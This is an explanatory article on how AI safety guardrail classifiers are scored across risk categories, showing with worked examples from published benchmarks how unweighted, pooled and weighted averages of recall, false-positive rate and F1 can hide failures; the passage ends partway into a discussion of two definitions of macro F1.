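# Averaging Guardrail Scores Across Risk Categories: When an Unweighted Mean Hides Failures

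## What guardrail scores measure and what an average does to them

A guardrail is a classifier that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's response, as safe or unsafe. Some guardrails also name the type of harm, such as self-harm or fraud. Companies that build products on large language models run guardrails alongside the main model and block what the guardrails flag. Researchers compare guardrails on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts or responses with known labels. Benchmark publishers typically report a separate score for each type of harm, and often add each guardrail's average across all types.

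### Guardrails and risk categories

A guardrail can sit before the main model, after it, or on both sides. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, explains the reasons for each position. An input guard checks the user's prompt, and blocking a prompt saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the response, because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. Some products screen only one side, while some guardrails can score the prompt and response in a single call.

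Most guardrails are language models trained for this one job, and the current open ones have 1 to 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026). A general-purpose model with a suitable instruction can do the same job. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems of both kinds from 17 developers. One advantage of a separate guardrail is that its owner can retrain it when a policy changes without changing the main model.

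Benchmarks divide harm into risk categories because guardrails do much better on some types of harm than on others, and a single "unsafe" class would hide the difference. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents and tested 19 guardrails on them. On the categories taken from Instagram's rules, the guardrails' mean F1 (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

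There is no agreed list of categories. BELLS-O has eleven:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
- cyber offences
- harm to minors
- harmful manipulation
- hate speech
- illegal activities
- integrity and quality
- physical harm
- privacy
- self-harm
- sexual content

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues use seven risk categories, made by merging the twelve hazards of AILuminate, a public standard from the industry consortium MLCommons. They merged them partly because some hazards had too few public training examples to stand alone. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) groups nine existing datasets, 32,460 examples in all, into fifteen categories. *AprielGuard* (2025) warns that datasets and guardrails often define their categories in incompatible ways, which makes direct comparison by category unreliable.

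The choice of category list affects any average taken over it. Waibl and colleagues rejected some earlier lists because they gave cyber attacks several entries and put assault, drug offences and harassment together in one. An unweighted mean counts a harm with three entries three times. When a list merges harms, a good score on the merged category could conceal a poor one on any of them. The physical-harm category of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, for example, covers instructions for violence, for conventional weapons and for CBRN weapons.

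The list of categories can also depend on whether the guardrail checks inputs or outputs. BELLS-O tests input guards on 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of the eleven categories plus 300 benign ones. Its test of output guards drops hate speech, because the hate-speech prompts are mostly statements and a model's reply tends to agree with them without adding new harmful information. The output average therefore covers ten categories and is not directly comparable with the input average.

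### From four counts to four scores

Every guardrail score is calculated from four counts. Suppose a fraud category has 100 unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The safe prompts might ask how to report a scam or how banks detect forged cheques. A guardrail flags 80 of the unsafe prompts and misses 20, and it flags 10 of the safe prompts and allows 90.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail passes it |
|---|---|---|
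| Unsafe (100) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Safe (100) | 10 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" here means flagged, and "true" means the guardrail's verdict agrees with the benchmark's label. A false negative is harmful material that the guardrail lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate request that it blocks.

Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the guardrail flags, TP/(TP + FN). Here it is 80/100, or 0.80.

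The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe examples that the guardrail wrongly flags, FP/(FP + TN). Here it is 10/100, or 0.10. Unlike the other three scores, FPR is better when it is lower.

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, TP/(TP + FP). The guardrail flagged 90 prompts and 80 of them were unsafe, so precision is 80/90, or 0.89.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Here it is 160/190, or 0.84. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guardrail that flags only a few obvious cases and misses the rest gets a low F1, even if every flag is correct. With a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, for example, the ordinary mean is 0.55 but the F1 is only 0.18.

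Recall alone is easy to inflate. A guardrail that flags everything has a recall of 1.00, but its FPR is also 1.00, which would make the product behind it unusable. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for a local language setting, includes FPR among its measures because false positives in live use had hurt the user experience and raised maintenance costs. Kang and colleagues report recall, FPR and F1 for similar reasons. In their social media tests, where about half the examples were safe, the guardrails missed unsafe content more often than they flagged safe content, with a mean precision of 0.701 and a mean recall of 0.479.

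F1 combines both kinds of error into one number, so it loses information even before anyone averages over categories. Suppose a second guardrail flags 96 of the 100 unsafe fraud prompts and 32 of the 100 safe ones. Its F1 is 192/228, again 0.84. The first guardrail lets 20 harmful prompts through and blocks 10 legitimate ones, while the second lets 4 through and blocks 32. A bank that runs a public help desk and a company that screens for organised fraud would probably choose different guardrails.

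Da Cruz Filho and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B, an open guardrail from Meta, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. It flagged 4,241 of the harmful prompts, missed 1,520, and wrongly flagged 29 of the harmless ones. Recall is therefore 0.736, FPR 0.048 and precision 0.993. Precision is this high mainly because harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by nearly ten to one, which left few chances for a false alarm. With equal numbers of each, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 0.94 (calculated from their counts, not reported in the paper).

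### The layout of a results table

A benchmark that scores each category usually has a table with guardrails in rows, risk categories in columns and an average in the last column. The table below takes four rows from a table of F1 scores in da Cruz Filho and colleagues, with categories ordered from the first guardrail's highest score to its lowest. Two rows are the larger and smaller versions of Llama Guard 3. The other two are Qwen2.5-0.5B and DistilBERT, much smaller models that the researchers trained to reproduce the larger Llama Guard 3's labels.

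| Guardrail | Physical harm | Sexual content | Self-harm | Hate, defamation | Harmful advice | Sensitive information | Illicit acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.684 | 0.513 | 0.416 | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.556 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.610 | 0.762 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.366 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.354 | 0.503 |
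| DistilBERT | 0.703 | 0.646 | 0.671 | 0.482 | 0.309 | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.500 |
| Number of examples | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76 | 200 | 100 | 1,176 |

In this table, a guardrail gets credit only when it names the right category. A low score can therefore mean that it passed prompts as safe or that it flagged them under the wrong category. Other benchmarks give credit for any "unsafe" verdict, so it helps to check which rule applies before reading a column.

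The averages in the last column differ by only 0.003 for the bottom two guardrails, DistilBERT and Qwen, but DistilBERT leads by 0.129 on self-harm and Qwen leads by 0.110 on harmful advice. Someone who saw only the averages would call the two interchangeable.

Many summaries leave out the scores for each category. The headline chart in Artificial Analysis' comparison, for example, shows a mean of F1 scores over three datasets, with no breakdown by type of harm. Each dataset's score already combines all the harms in that dataset, so averaging across datasets obscures the category results further.

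### Two guardrails at 0.81

Suppose a benchmark has ten risk categories. Guardrail A scores 0.90 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, while guardrail B scores 0.81 in all ten. Both average 0.81, so the average doesn't reveal A's failure in the tenth category.

Suppose that the scores are recall and that each of ten categories holds 100 unsafe prompts. Guardrail A misses 10 prompts in each of nine categories and all 100 in the tenth, while Guardrail B misses 19 in every category. Both miss 190 prompts in total, so both have a mean recall of 81%. The mean accurately measures how much harmful material gets through the whole test, but it doesn't show which categories the misses fall in, which is what matters for most decisions about a guardrail.

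A buyer wants to know whether the category with zero recall is a harm that its own users will bring up. If the tenth category is self-harm, guardrail A is unsuitable for a counselling service because it would let every self-harm prompt through. A company whose assistant answers questions about software licences might reasonably prefer A, since it is better than B in every other category. For high-stakes products such as clinical tools, Artificial Analysis likewise advises giving more weight to recall on domain-specific harms than to aggregate F1. The buyer also needs the false positive rate, because a guardrail with an average recall of 0.81 could block one safe request in a hundred or one in three.

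A developer would improve the two guardrails differently. Guardrail B needs to get somewhat better in every category, perhaps with a larger model or a lower threshold for flagging. Guardrail A fails in only one category. The cause may be a coverage gap, meaning that nobody built or configured the guardrail to detect that harm, and adding training examples or running a second detector for it may be enough. Averages also obscure how changes during development affect individual categories. When Da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed a training step that gave extra weight to rare categories, the average F1 of a small test model fell from 0.422 to 0.251, but its F1 on self-harm, the rarest category in their training data, fell from 0.573 to 0.196.

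An auditor has to establish that a guardrail handles each harm named in a law, standard or contract. Waibl and colleagues built their categories with this use in mind. Three of the eleven correspond to systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If guardrail A's zero falls on CBRN, its overall score of 0.81 is no evidence that it covers that risk. The auditor would also ask how many prompts the zero is based on, since missing 5 out of 5 is much weaker evidence than missing 100 out of 100.

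Benchmarks use three kinds of average. The unweighted mean, or macro average, is the most common and is what "average" has meant so far. It gives every category equal weight, however many examples the category has. The pooled score, or micro average, adds up the counts from all categories and computes one score from the totals. The weighted mean gives each category a stated weight, based for example on its number of examples or the severity of a failure there.

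In the invented case, every category has the same number of unsafe prompts, so all three kinds of average give a recall of 0.81 unless someone sets the weights by cost. Real benchmarks rarely have equal numbers in each category, and the label on the last column does not always show which kind of average was used. Kang and colleagues label theirs "Avg". In their table of F1 scores for risks drawn from the State Bar of Texas's guidance, the first version of Llama Guard scores 0.571, 0.333, 0, 0, 0 and 0.333 in six categories. The unweighted mean is 0.206, but the printed average is 0.222, which matches the pooled score reconstructed from the accompanying recall table (the unweighted mean and pooled score are calculated from the published cells).

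## Computing the scores of a single category

A request for help forging cheques belongs to the fraud category, but most safe examples in a benchmark, such as a request for a soup recipe, belong to no risk category. Recall uses only unsafe examples, so a set of labelled fraud prompts is enough to compute it for fraud. FPR, precision and F1 require safe examples, so their values for a category depend on which safe examples the benchmark's designers assigned to it.

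### Where the safe examples come from

Kang and colleagues paired each unsafe example with a safe one. They had a language model with little safety training write a prompt that breaks a specific rule. Then, in a step they call detoxification prompting, a model wrote a version that stays on the same topic but complies with the rule. The safe version can still mention sensitive things. If the unsafe prompt is about forging cheques, for example, the safe one might ask how a bank teller recognises a forgery. Each category then has as many safe examples as unsafe ones, and its FPR measures how often the guardrail mistakes a harmless request on that topic for a harmful one.

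Waibl and colleagues instead use one pool of 300 benign prompts for all eleven of their categories. They took two-thirds of the pool from an existing dataset and wrote the rest by hand, aiming for a wide range of topics and leaving out borderline prompts.

The two designs can give very different results for the same guardrail. Suppose a guardrail flags every prompt that mentions suicide. It would have high recall on self-harm under either design. Its FPR on self-harm would be close to 1 with twins, because most of the safe twins would also mention suicide, but its FPR would be close to 0 with a shared pool of varied everyday requests. A shared pool gives only one FPR for the whole guardrail, so it can't show that the guardrail overblocks on one topic. Waibl and colleagues report recall (which they call detection rate) and FPR separately, which avoids implying that each category has its own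 FPR.

Most real users' requests are far from the boundary of a safety rule, so an FPR measured on twins probably overstates how often the guardrail would block ordinary users. An FPR measured on unambiguous prompts is probably too low for a product whose users often discuss sensitive subjects, such as a health service.

Scores that use a shared pool of safe examples are harder to interpret when the pool comes from a different source than the unsafe examples. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 examples from four public datasets. After filtering, three of the datasets had only unsafe examples, so all 35,938 safe ones come from the fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. All 173 of the benchmark's examples of suicide and self-harm come from another dataset,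 BeaverTails, so an F1 for self-harm would partly measure how well a guardrail handles the difference in style between the two datasets. Harsh and colleagues list the single source of safe examples as a limitation, and for each category they report only recall and its complement, the share of unsafe examples missed.

Their safe pool is also much harder than Waibl and colleagues'. They label a RealToxicityPrompts example safe if its highest toxicity score is 0.5 or below, and about four in five of the safe examples score between 0.3 and 0.5 (calculated from their counts at different cut-offs). This may partly explain why Qwen Guard, the guardrail with the highest recall in the benchmark, flags 46% of the safe examples (calculated from its published recall and precision).

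A third design scores one category against all the rest. For fraud, the fraud prompts are the positives and every other example in the benchmark is a negative, whether it is safe or belongs to another type of harm. This works only for guardrails that name the type of harm. Suppose a guardrail gives only a safe or unsafe verdict and makes no mistakes on a benchmark of 300 benign prompts and 1,100 unsafe ones, 100 of which are fraud. Its 100 correct flags on fraud count as true positives, but its 1,000 correct flags on other harms count as false positives, so its F1 for fraud is 200/1,200, or 0.17.

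### F1 from recall and false-positive rate

The effect of the safe examples on F1 is easier to see with F1 written in terms of recall and FPR. Suppose a category has U unsafe examples and S safe ones, and write R for recall. The counts are then:

- TP = R × U
- FN = (1 − R) × U
- FP = FPR × S

Putting these into F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and dividing the top and bottom by U gives

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR × S/U)

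When the category has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, S/U is 1 and the formula becomes

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR)

For the first fraud guardrail in the previous section (recall 0.80, FPR 0.10), the formula gives 1.60/1.90, or 0.84, the same as the direct count.

The prevalence, p, is the share of examples that are unsafe, so S/U equals (1 − p)/p. As unsafe content becomes rarer, S/U grows and F1 falls, even if the guardrail's recall and FPR stay the same. The table applies the formula to both fraud guardrails from the previous section and to a guardrail that flags everything.

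| Unsafe share of examples | Recall 0.80, FPR 0.10 | Recall 0.96, FPR 0.32 | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The two fraud guardrails tie only when half the examples are unsafe. If more than half are unsafe, the second guardrail scores higher, and if fewer are, the first does. A benchmark designer can therefore change their ranking by adding safe examples.

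*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) analyses this dependence for classifiers in general. The recall of a class doesn't change with the number of examples of other classes, but its precision and F1 do. In a two-class example, Opitz doubles the size of one class while keeping the classifier's error rates the same. The recall of the other class stays at 0.60, its precision falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.60 (calculated from the published counts).

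Harsh and colleagues' benchmark has a larger example, for which they relabelled RealToxicityPrompts with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. Fewer examples count as unsafe at higher cut-offs, so the unsafe share of the whole benchmark drops from 90.6% to 24.4%. Qwen Guard's F1 falls from 0.819 to 0.494, although its verdicts stay the same and its recall rises from 0.712 to 0.923. Part of the fall comes from the new labels, since many flags that were correct at 0.3 are false alarms at 0.7. But the change in prevalence alone would have a similar effect. If Qwen Guard kept its recall and FPR from the default cut-off of 0.5, where its F1 is 0.756, cutting the unsafe share to 24.4% would lower its F1 to 0.515 (calculated from the published figures).

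The share of unsafe examples can differ between categories, and this affects scores such as F1. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 on both fraud and self-harm, but half of the fraud examples are unsafe and only one-tenth of the self-harm examples are. Its F1 is 0.84 on fraud and 0.59 on self-harm. A reader would think the guardrail was weak on self-harm, and an average of the two scores would include the same distortion.

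The simplest remedy is to compute recall and FPR for each category and put them into the balanced formula, regardless of the actual numbers of examples. Opitz describes an equivalent method called prevalence calibration, which rescales the counts so that every class has the same size. Calibration makes the categories comparable, but the result doesn't predict precision in live use. To estimate how many flags its reviewers will have to dismiss, a team needs the unsafe share of its own traffic. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, the guardrail with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 0.07, so about 93 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

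The balanced formula can also recover an unpublished FPR. If a category has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a table gives both F1 and recall (R), then FPR = 2R/F1 − 1 − R. This works only if F1 was computed from a single set of counts, not by averaging several F1 scores.

### Guardrails that flag everything or nothing

Two useless guardrails make good baselines for any category score. One flags every example and the other flags none.

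In a balanced category, the guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.667. If every category is balanced, its mean F1 is also 0.667. More generally, its F1 in a category is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence.

A guardrail that flags everything also has the highest F1 of any guardrail that ignores what the prompt contains. A guardrail that flags a random half of the examples has a recall and an FPR of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.50 in a balanced category. Flagging a larger random share raises F1. Any F1 below 0.667 in a balanced category is therefore lower than a guardrail could get without reading the prompts. A guardrail with such a score may still be more useful than one that flags everything, because it lets some legitimate requests through, but its lower F1 does not show this.

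Published guardrails often score below the baseline of flagging every example. In Kang and colleagues' code-generation domain, all 19 guardrails have an F1 below 0.667, and the best has 0.640. In their law domain, Llama Guard 2 flags 86.6% of the unsafe examples but has an F1 of only 0.622. On the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, where 54.7% of the examples are unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.707 (calculated from their counts) and beat 8 of the 14 guardrails. It would also come first in their main table, which ranks guardrails by recall. Harsh and colleagues chose recall because they consider missed harm riskier than a false alarm.

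The baseline can also show how a published figure was calculated. In the cybersecurity domain of Kang and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma has a recall of 0.400 and an F1 of 0.268. For a single balanced set with that recall, F1 can't be lower than 0.333, its value when FPR is 1. The published F1 is therefore probably an average over several smaller sets. It would fit a guardrail that flagged everything in two-fifths of those sets and nothing in the rest, since 0.4 × 0.667 is 0.267. This is only an inference from two published numbers, but if it is correct, the guardrail is useless in every set.

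When prevalence varies, the baseline of flagging everything needs to be calculated for each column. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their guardrail for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools) with 19 other systems, using the unweighted mean of F1 scores on six datasets of recorded agent behaviour. The columns are datasets rather than risk categories, but the arithmetic is the same. The unsafe share ranges from 50% to 100%, so flagging everything would give an F1 between 0.667 and 1.000. Its average, calculated from the published counts, would be 0.798, which only four of the 20 systems exceed. On the OpenAgentSafety dataset, it would score 0.791, while the best system in the main comparison scores 0.628.

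A guardrail that flags nothing has a recall of 0, an FPR of 0 and an F1 of 0, yet it comes top in any table that ranks guardrails by average FPR. Real guardrails can also have recall this low. OpenAI's text moderation API has a published recall of 0.00 in five of the twelve columns of Kang and colleagues' main table, so a low FPR in those columns would not be evidence that it works well. An average FPR is only meaningful alongside the recall for the same categories.

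A table of category F1 scores can include a row for a guardrail that flags everything. This row is quick to compute and shows what score a guardrail can get in each category without distinguishing harmful content from safe content.

### Undefined cells

A score is undefined when its denominator is zero. Recall is undefined when a category has no unsafe examples, FPR when it has no safe ones, and precision when the guardrail flags nothing. F1 is undefined only when TP, FP and FN are all zero, meaning the category has no unsafe examples and the guardrail flags nothing.

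Evaluators usually score these cells as 0, score them as 1 or leave them out of the average. The next table shows how each choice affects a mean over ten categories. In the middle column, a guardrail has a recall of 0.80 in nine categories and the tenth has no unsafe examples. In the last column, a guardrail has a precision of 0.90 in nine categories and flags nothing in the tenth.

| Treatment of the undefined cell | Mean recall | Mean precision |
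|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Score it 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Leave it out | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Recall is undefined for every guardrail in this category because the dataset has no positive examples there. Scoring it 0 lowers all the guardrails' means equally and makes 0.90 the highest possible mean. Scoring it 1 gives credit for a test that never took place. Leaving it out is better, provided the publisher states that the mean covers nine categories.

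Precision is undefined in the tenth category because the guardrail flagged nothing there. If the category contains unsafe examples, the guardrail missed all of them, yet scoring its precision as 1 would raise its average. Leaving the cell out would mean that this guardrail's average covers nine categories while another's covers ten. Zero is the safest value here. Computing F1 directly from the counts avoids the problem, because 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) is 0 whenever there are unsafe examples and the guardrail catches none.

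Jiang and colleagues state that they set precision, recall and F1 to zero whenever the denominator is zero. Many papers don't state their rule. People who compute scores with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, should check its zero_division setting, which determines the value it returns in these cases.

F1 is especially unstable in a category with no unsafe examples. If undefined scores are set to 1, a guardrail with no false alarms on 1,000 safe prompts gets an F1 of 1, and a guardrail with one false alarm gets 0. Of the four scores, only FPR is meaningful in such a category.

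The opposite case, a category with no safe examples, is more common and harder to spot, because precision and F1 are defined and look normal. With no safe examples to flag by mistake, any guardrail that flags anything has a precision of 1. F1 then depends only on recall, R, and equals 2R/(1 + R). In Harsh and colleagues' results for BeaverTails, the guardrail MetaHateBERT finds only 10% of the unsafe examples but has a precision of 1.0. One of Jiang and colleagues' six datasets, AgentHazard, has 2,653 unsafe examples and no safe ones. They point out that it can't measure false alarms, but its F1 still has a one-sixth weight in their overall average. Publishing recall and leaving the other scores blank is clearer for a category like this.

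A related problem is that guardrails built on language models sometimes return text without a usable verdict. Harsh and colleagues exclude these cases. For the guardrail GuardReasoner, they report a recall of 0.9860 on StrongREJECT, a set of 154 prompts after filtering. No whole number out of 154 gives that figure, but 141 out of 143 does, which suggests that they dropped 11 prompts. If a product let those 11 prompts through, its recall would be 141/154, or 0.916. Jiang and colleagues required a valid verdict from every system on all 7,369 examples before they computed any scores. When that isn't possible, a missing verdict should count as a flag or a pass, depending on what the product would do with it.

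### Flagging an example and naming its category

The scores above also depend on which verdicts count as flags. Qwen Guard returns one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or controversial. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, its recall was 0.840 and its precision 0.688. When they counted it as safe, recall was 0.468 and precision 0.891. The corresponding FPRs, calculated from these figures, are 0.46 and 0.07. A results table should therefore show how intermediate verdicts were counted, and that choice should match how the product will handle them.

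A guardrail's recall on a category depends on whether it has to name the right category or only flag the example. Suppose a guardrail flags 95 of 100 self-harm prompts, labeling 40 of them self-harm and 55 physical harm. Its recall on self-harm is 0.95 if any flag counts and 0.40 if the category has to match. The 0.95 figure matters for a product that blocks everything the guardrail flags, while the 0.40 figure matters for one that responds differently to each type of harm, for instance by showing a crisis line to users who mention self-harm.

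A guardrail can score much higher at separating safe from unsafe examples than at naming the category of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.699 on the first task and a mean F1 of 0.039 on the second. Much of this gap arises because the guardrail was trained on Meta's categories, while the benchmark has its own fifteen. After the same model was trained on the benchmark's categories, the two scores were 0.905 and 0.688. A low score for naming categories is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail misses a type of harm, unless the guardrail and the benchmark use the same categories.

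The category scores in that paper also leave out every safe example. The researchers scored each category against the other truly unsafe examples, to separate the skill of naming a harm from the simpler skill of detecting one. Safe prompts make up about half of the benchmark, so false alarms on that half have no effect on any category's score.

Leaving safe prompts out of a category's F1 can raise the score considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unsafe prompts concern self-harm. A guardrail correctly labels 80 of them as self-harm and wrongly gives that label to 20 of the other unsafe prompts. Its F1 for self-harm is 160/200, or 0.80. Now add 1,000 safe prompts, 150 of which the guardrail labels as self-harm. F1 falls to 160/350, or 0.46. The paper also reports accuracy and F1 for the decision between safe and unsafe. Those scores would reflect the 150 errors but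 wouldn't show that the guardrail had labeled all of them as self-harm.

Examples with several categories complicate the count further. In the same benchmark, 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. One, a story in which a hypnotist controls a teenage girl at an adult show, is labelled as child abuse, sexual content and non-violent unethical behaviour. A guardrail that flags the story only as sexual content gets a true positive in that category and a false negative in the other two, although it would have blocked the story. If a flag in any category counts as a detection, the guardrail gets a true positive in all three. The story counts towards three category scores, so the category sizes add up to more than the number of unsafe examples.

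## Choosing between unweighted, pooled and weighted averages

Once each category has a score, a benchmark's publisher has to decide how much each category counts towards the average. That decision can change which guardrail ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the category scores.

### What each average treats as equal

Suppose a benchmark has K categories with scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_K. The unweighted mean is

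(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

An unweighted mean gives every category equal weight. If self-harm has 50 examples and hate speech has 5,000, each self-harm example counts 100 times as much as each hate-speech example.

The weighted mean is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where the weights add up to 1. What it treats as equal depends on the weights. Weights proportional to the number of examples make every example count the same, while weights based on cost make a failure in an expensive category count for more. The unweighted mean is the special case in which every weight is 1/K.

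A pooled score, computed once from the total counts, treats examples as equal.

Pooled recall is also a weighted mean. If a category has U unsafe examples and the guardrail's recall there is R, the guardrail catches R × U of them. Adding these up over all categories and dividing by the total number of unsafe examples gives

pooled recall = (U₁R₁ + U₂R₂ + … + U_K R_K) / (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_K)

Pooled recall weights each category by its share of the unsafe examples. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 0.90 on 900 fraud prompts and 0.30 on 100 self-harm prompts. It catches 840 of the 1,000, so its pooled recall is 0.84, while the unweighted mean is 0.60. With 500 prompts in each category, both averages would be 0.60. The two are equal whenever the categories have the same number of unsafe examples.

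The other pooled scores are weighted means too, each with its own weights:

| Pooled score | Weight of a category |
|---|---|
| Recall | Its unsafe examples, TP + FN |
| FPR | Its safe examples, FP + TN |
| Precision | Its flagged examples, TP + FP |
| F1 | Its unsafe examples plus its flagged examples, 2TP + FP + FN |

In each row, the weight is the score's denominator. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a theoretical paper on classification metrics, treats this as a general rule for scores whose numerator and denominator are both plain sums of counts. The rule doesn't hold for every ratio. The paper gives the counterexample of a squared ratio, for which pooling and weighting by denominators give different results.

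The weights for recall and FPR depend only on the test set, so they are the same for every guardrail. The weights for precision and F1 also depend on how many examples the guardrail flags, so two guardrails tested on the same examples can have different weights.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) argues that mean F1 is not meaningful, whether the weights are equal or follow the number of examples. Recall is a proportion of the unsafe examples and precision is a proportion of the flagged ones, so the sizes of those groups are natural weights. F1 has no natural weight because its denominator adds the sizes of the two groups, which counts every correct flag twice and doesn't give the size of any real group of examples. Most guardrail benchmarks publish a mean F1 anyway. A publisher who accepts this argument can average recall and FPR separately, since both have a plain meaning under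 any stated weights.

Pooled recall is the chance that the guardrail catches an unsafe example drawn at random from the whole test set. The unweighted mean of the categories' recall scores, as Opitz points out, is the chance that it catches an unsafe example drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. Pooled recall better predicts recall in live use if the test set has the same mix of harms as the product's traffic. Benchmarks seldom have that mix, because the size of a category usually depends on how much labelled data was available. Opitz suggests leaning towards equal weights when the mix in live use is uncertain.

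### Pooled and unweighted recall on one benchmark

The benchmark of 14 guardrails by Harsh and colleagues shows that pooled and unweighted averages can rank guardrails differently. Its main results table ranks them by pooled recall over 43,393 unsafe examples. A separate table gives recall in each of eight categories, from which readers can calculate the unweighted mean. The top seven guardrails and the bottom four have the same rank under both averages, but the order of the three in between is reversed.

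| Recall | EthicalEye | PoliteGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.923 | 0.826 | 0.189 |
| Harassment | 0.895 | 0.840 | 0.287 |
| Sexual content | 0.775 | 0.403 | 0.500 |
| Hate speech | 0.483 | 0.696 | 0.608 |
| Threats | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.507 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.416 | 0.532 | 0.923 |
| Health misinformation | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.723 |
| Violence | 0.186 | 0.401 | 0.877 |
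| Pooled | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.511 |
| Unweighted mean (calculated) | 0.542 | 0.561 | 0.577 |

EthicalEye is a small toxicity classifier, and PoliteGuard is a small politeness classifier whose "impolite" label Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. GuardReasoner is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Neither average shows that EthicalEye catches 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence, while GuardReasoner catches 19% of the profanity and 88% of the violence.

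EthicalEye leads in pooled recall because 73% of the unsafe examples (31,583) come from RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark's main source of profanity and threats and also a source of harassment and hate speech. BeaverTails, which contributes violence, sexual content, health misinformation and self-harm, supplies another 27%. The other two datasets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, have 257 examples between them. EthicalEye's recall is 0.715 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.308 on BeaverTails, while GuardReasoner's is 0.397 and 0.817. If the two small datasets are ignored, EthicalEye beats GuardReasoner only when RealToxicityPrompts makes up more than about 62% of the pool (calculated from the published recalls). If Harsh and colleagues had taken half as many examples from RealToxicityPrompts, GuardReasoner would have had the higher pooled recall.

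One row in the paper's appendix contradicts this comparison. It shows GuardReasoner missing 39.0% of examples overall, which implies a recall of 0.610 and would put it slightly ahead of EthicalEye in the pool as well. The main results table gives its recall as 0.511, and the recalls for the four datasets combine to about that figure, so the appendix row is probably a mistake or comes from another run. The swap between EthicalEye and PoliteGuard doesn't depend on that row.

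Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. PoliteGuard flags 59% of the unsafe examples but also more than half of the safe ones, so it barely separates the two. The pooled false positive rate is about 0.36 for EthicalEye and 0.22 for GuardReasoner (all figures here are calculated from published recall and precision). Given these figures, a buyer might prefer GuardReasoner however recall is averaged.

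To recompute a pooled recall from category scores, a reader needs to know how many unsafe examples each category contains and whether the categories overlap. Harsh and colleagues report a total of 43,393 unsafe examples, but their category sizes add up to 78,380. Overlap could explain the difference if the average unsafe example belonged to 1.8 categories. More likely, the sizes include safe examples, since 78,380 is close to the 79,331 examples in the whole benchmark. In that case, each example probably has only one category. Either way, the printed sizes can't serve as weights. Using them gives a recall of 0.642 for EthicalEye and 0.470 for GuardReasoner, and neither matches the published figure.

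Where categories overlap, pooling over categories counts some examples more than once. Suppose a test has ten unsafe prompts, and the guardrail catches all five that have one label each but misses all five that have three labels each. It catches half of the prompts but only 5 of the 20 labels, so recall pooled over labels is 0.25. The pooled F1 in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* also adds up labels, which suits the paper's purpose of measuring how well guardrails name harms. A publisher who wants the share of harmful prompts caught should count each prompt once.

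A weighted mean with stated weights would serve most buyers better than either published average. In a hypothetical gaming chat service, 50% of unsafe messages are harassment, 30% profanity, 10% hate speech and 10% threats. With those weights, EthicalEye's recall is 0.82 and GuardReasoner's is 0.31. For a hypothetical counselling service whose unsafe messages are 60% self-harm, 20% violence and 20% health misinformation, EthicalEye's recall is 0.33 and GuardReasoner's is 0.87. These figures assume that the benchmark's examples resemble each service's own messages.

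### The two formulas called macro F1

F1 adds a further difficulty because "macro F1" has two definitions. One is the mean of the category F1 scores. The other is the F1 score computed from the mean precision and mean recall over all categories. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found both definitions in published research.

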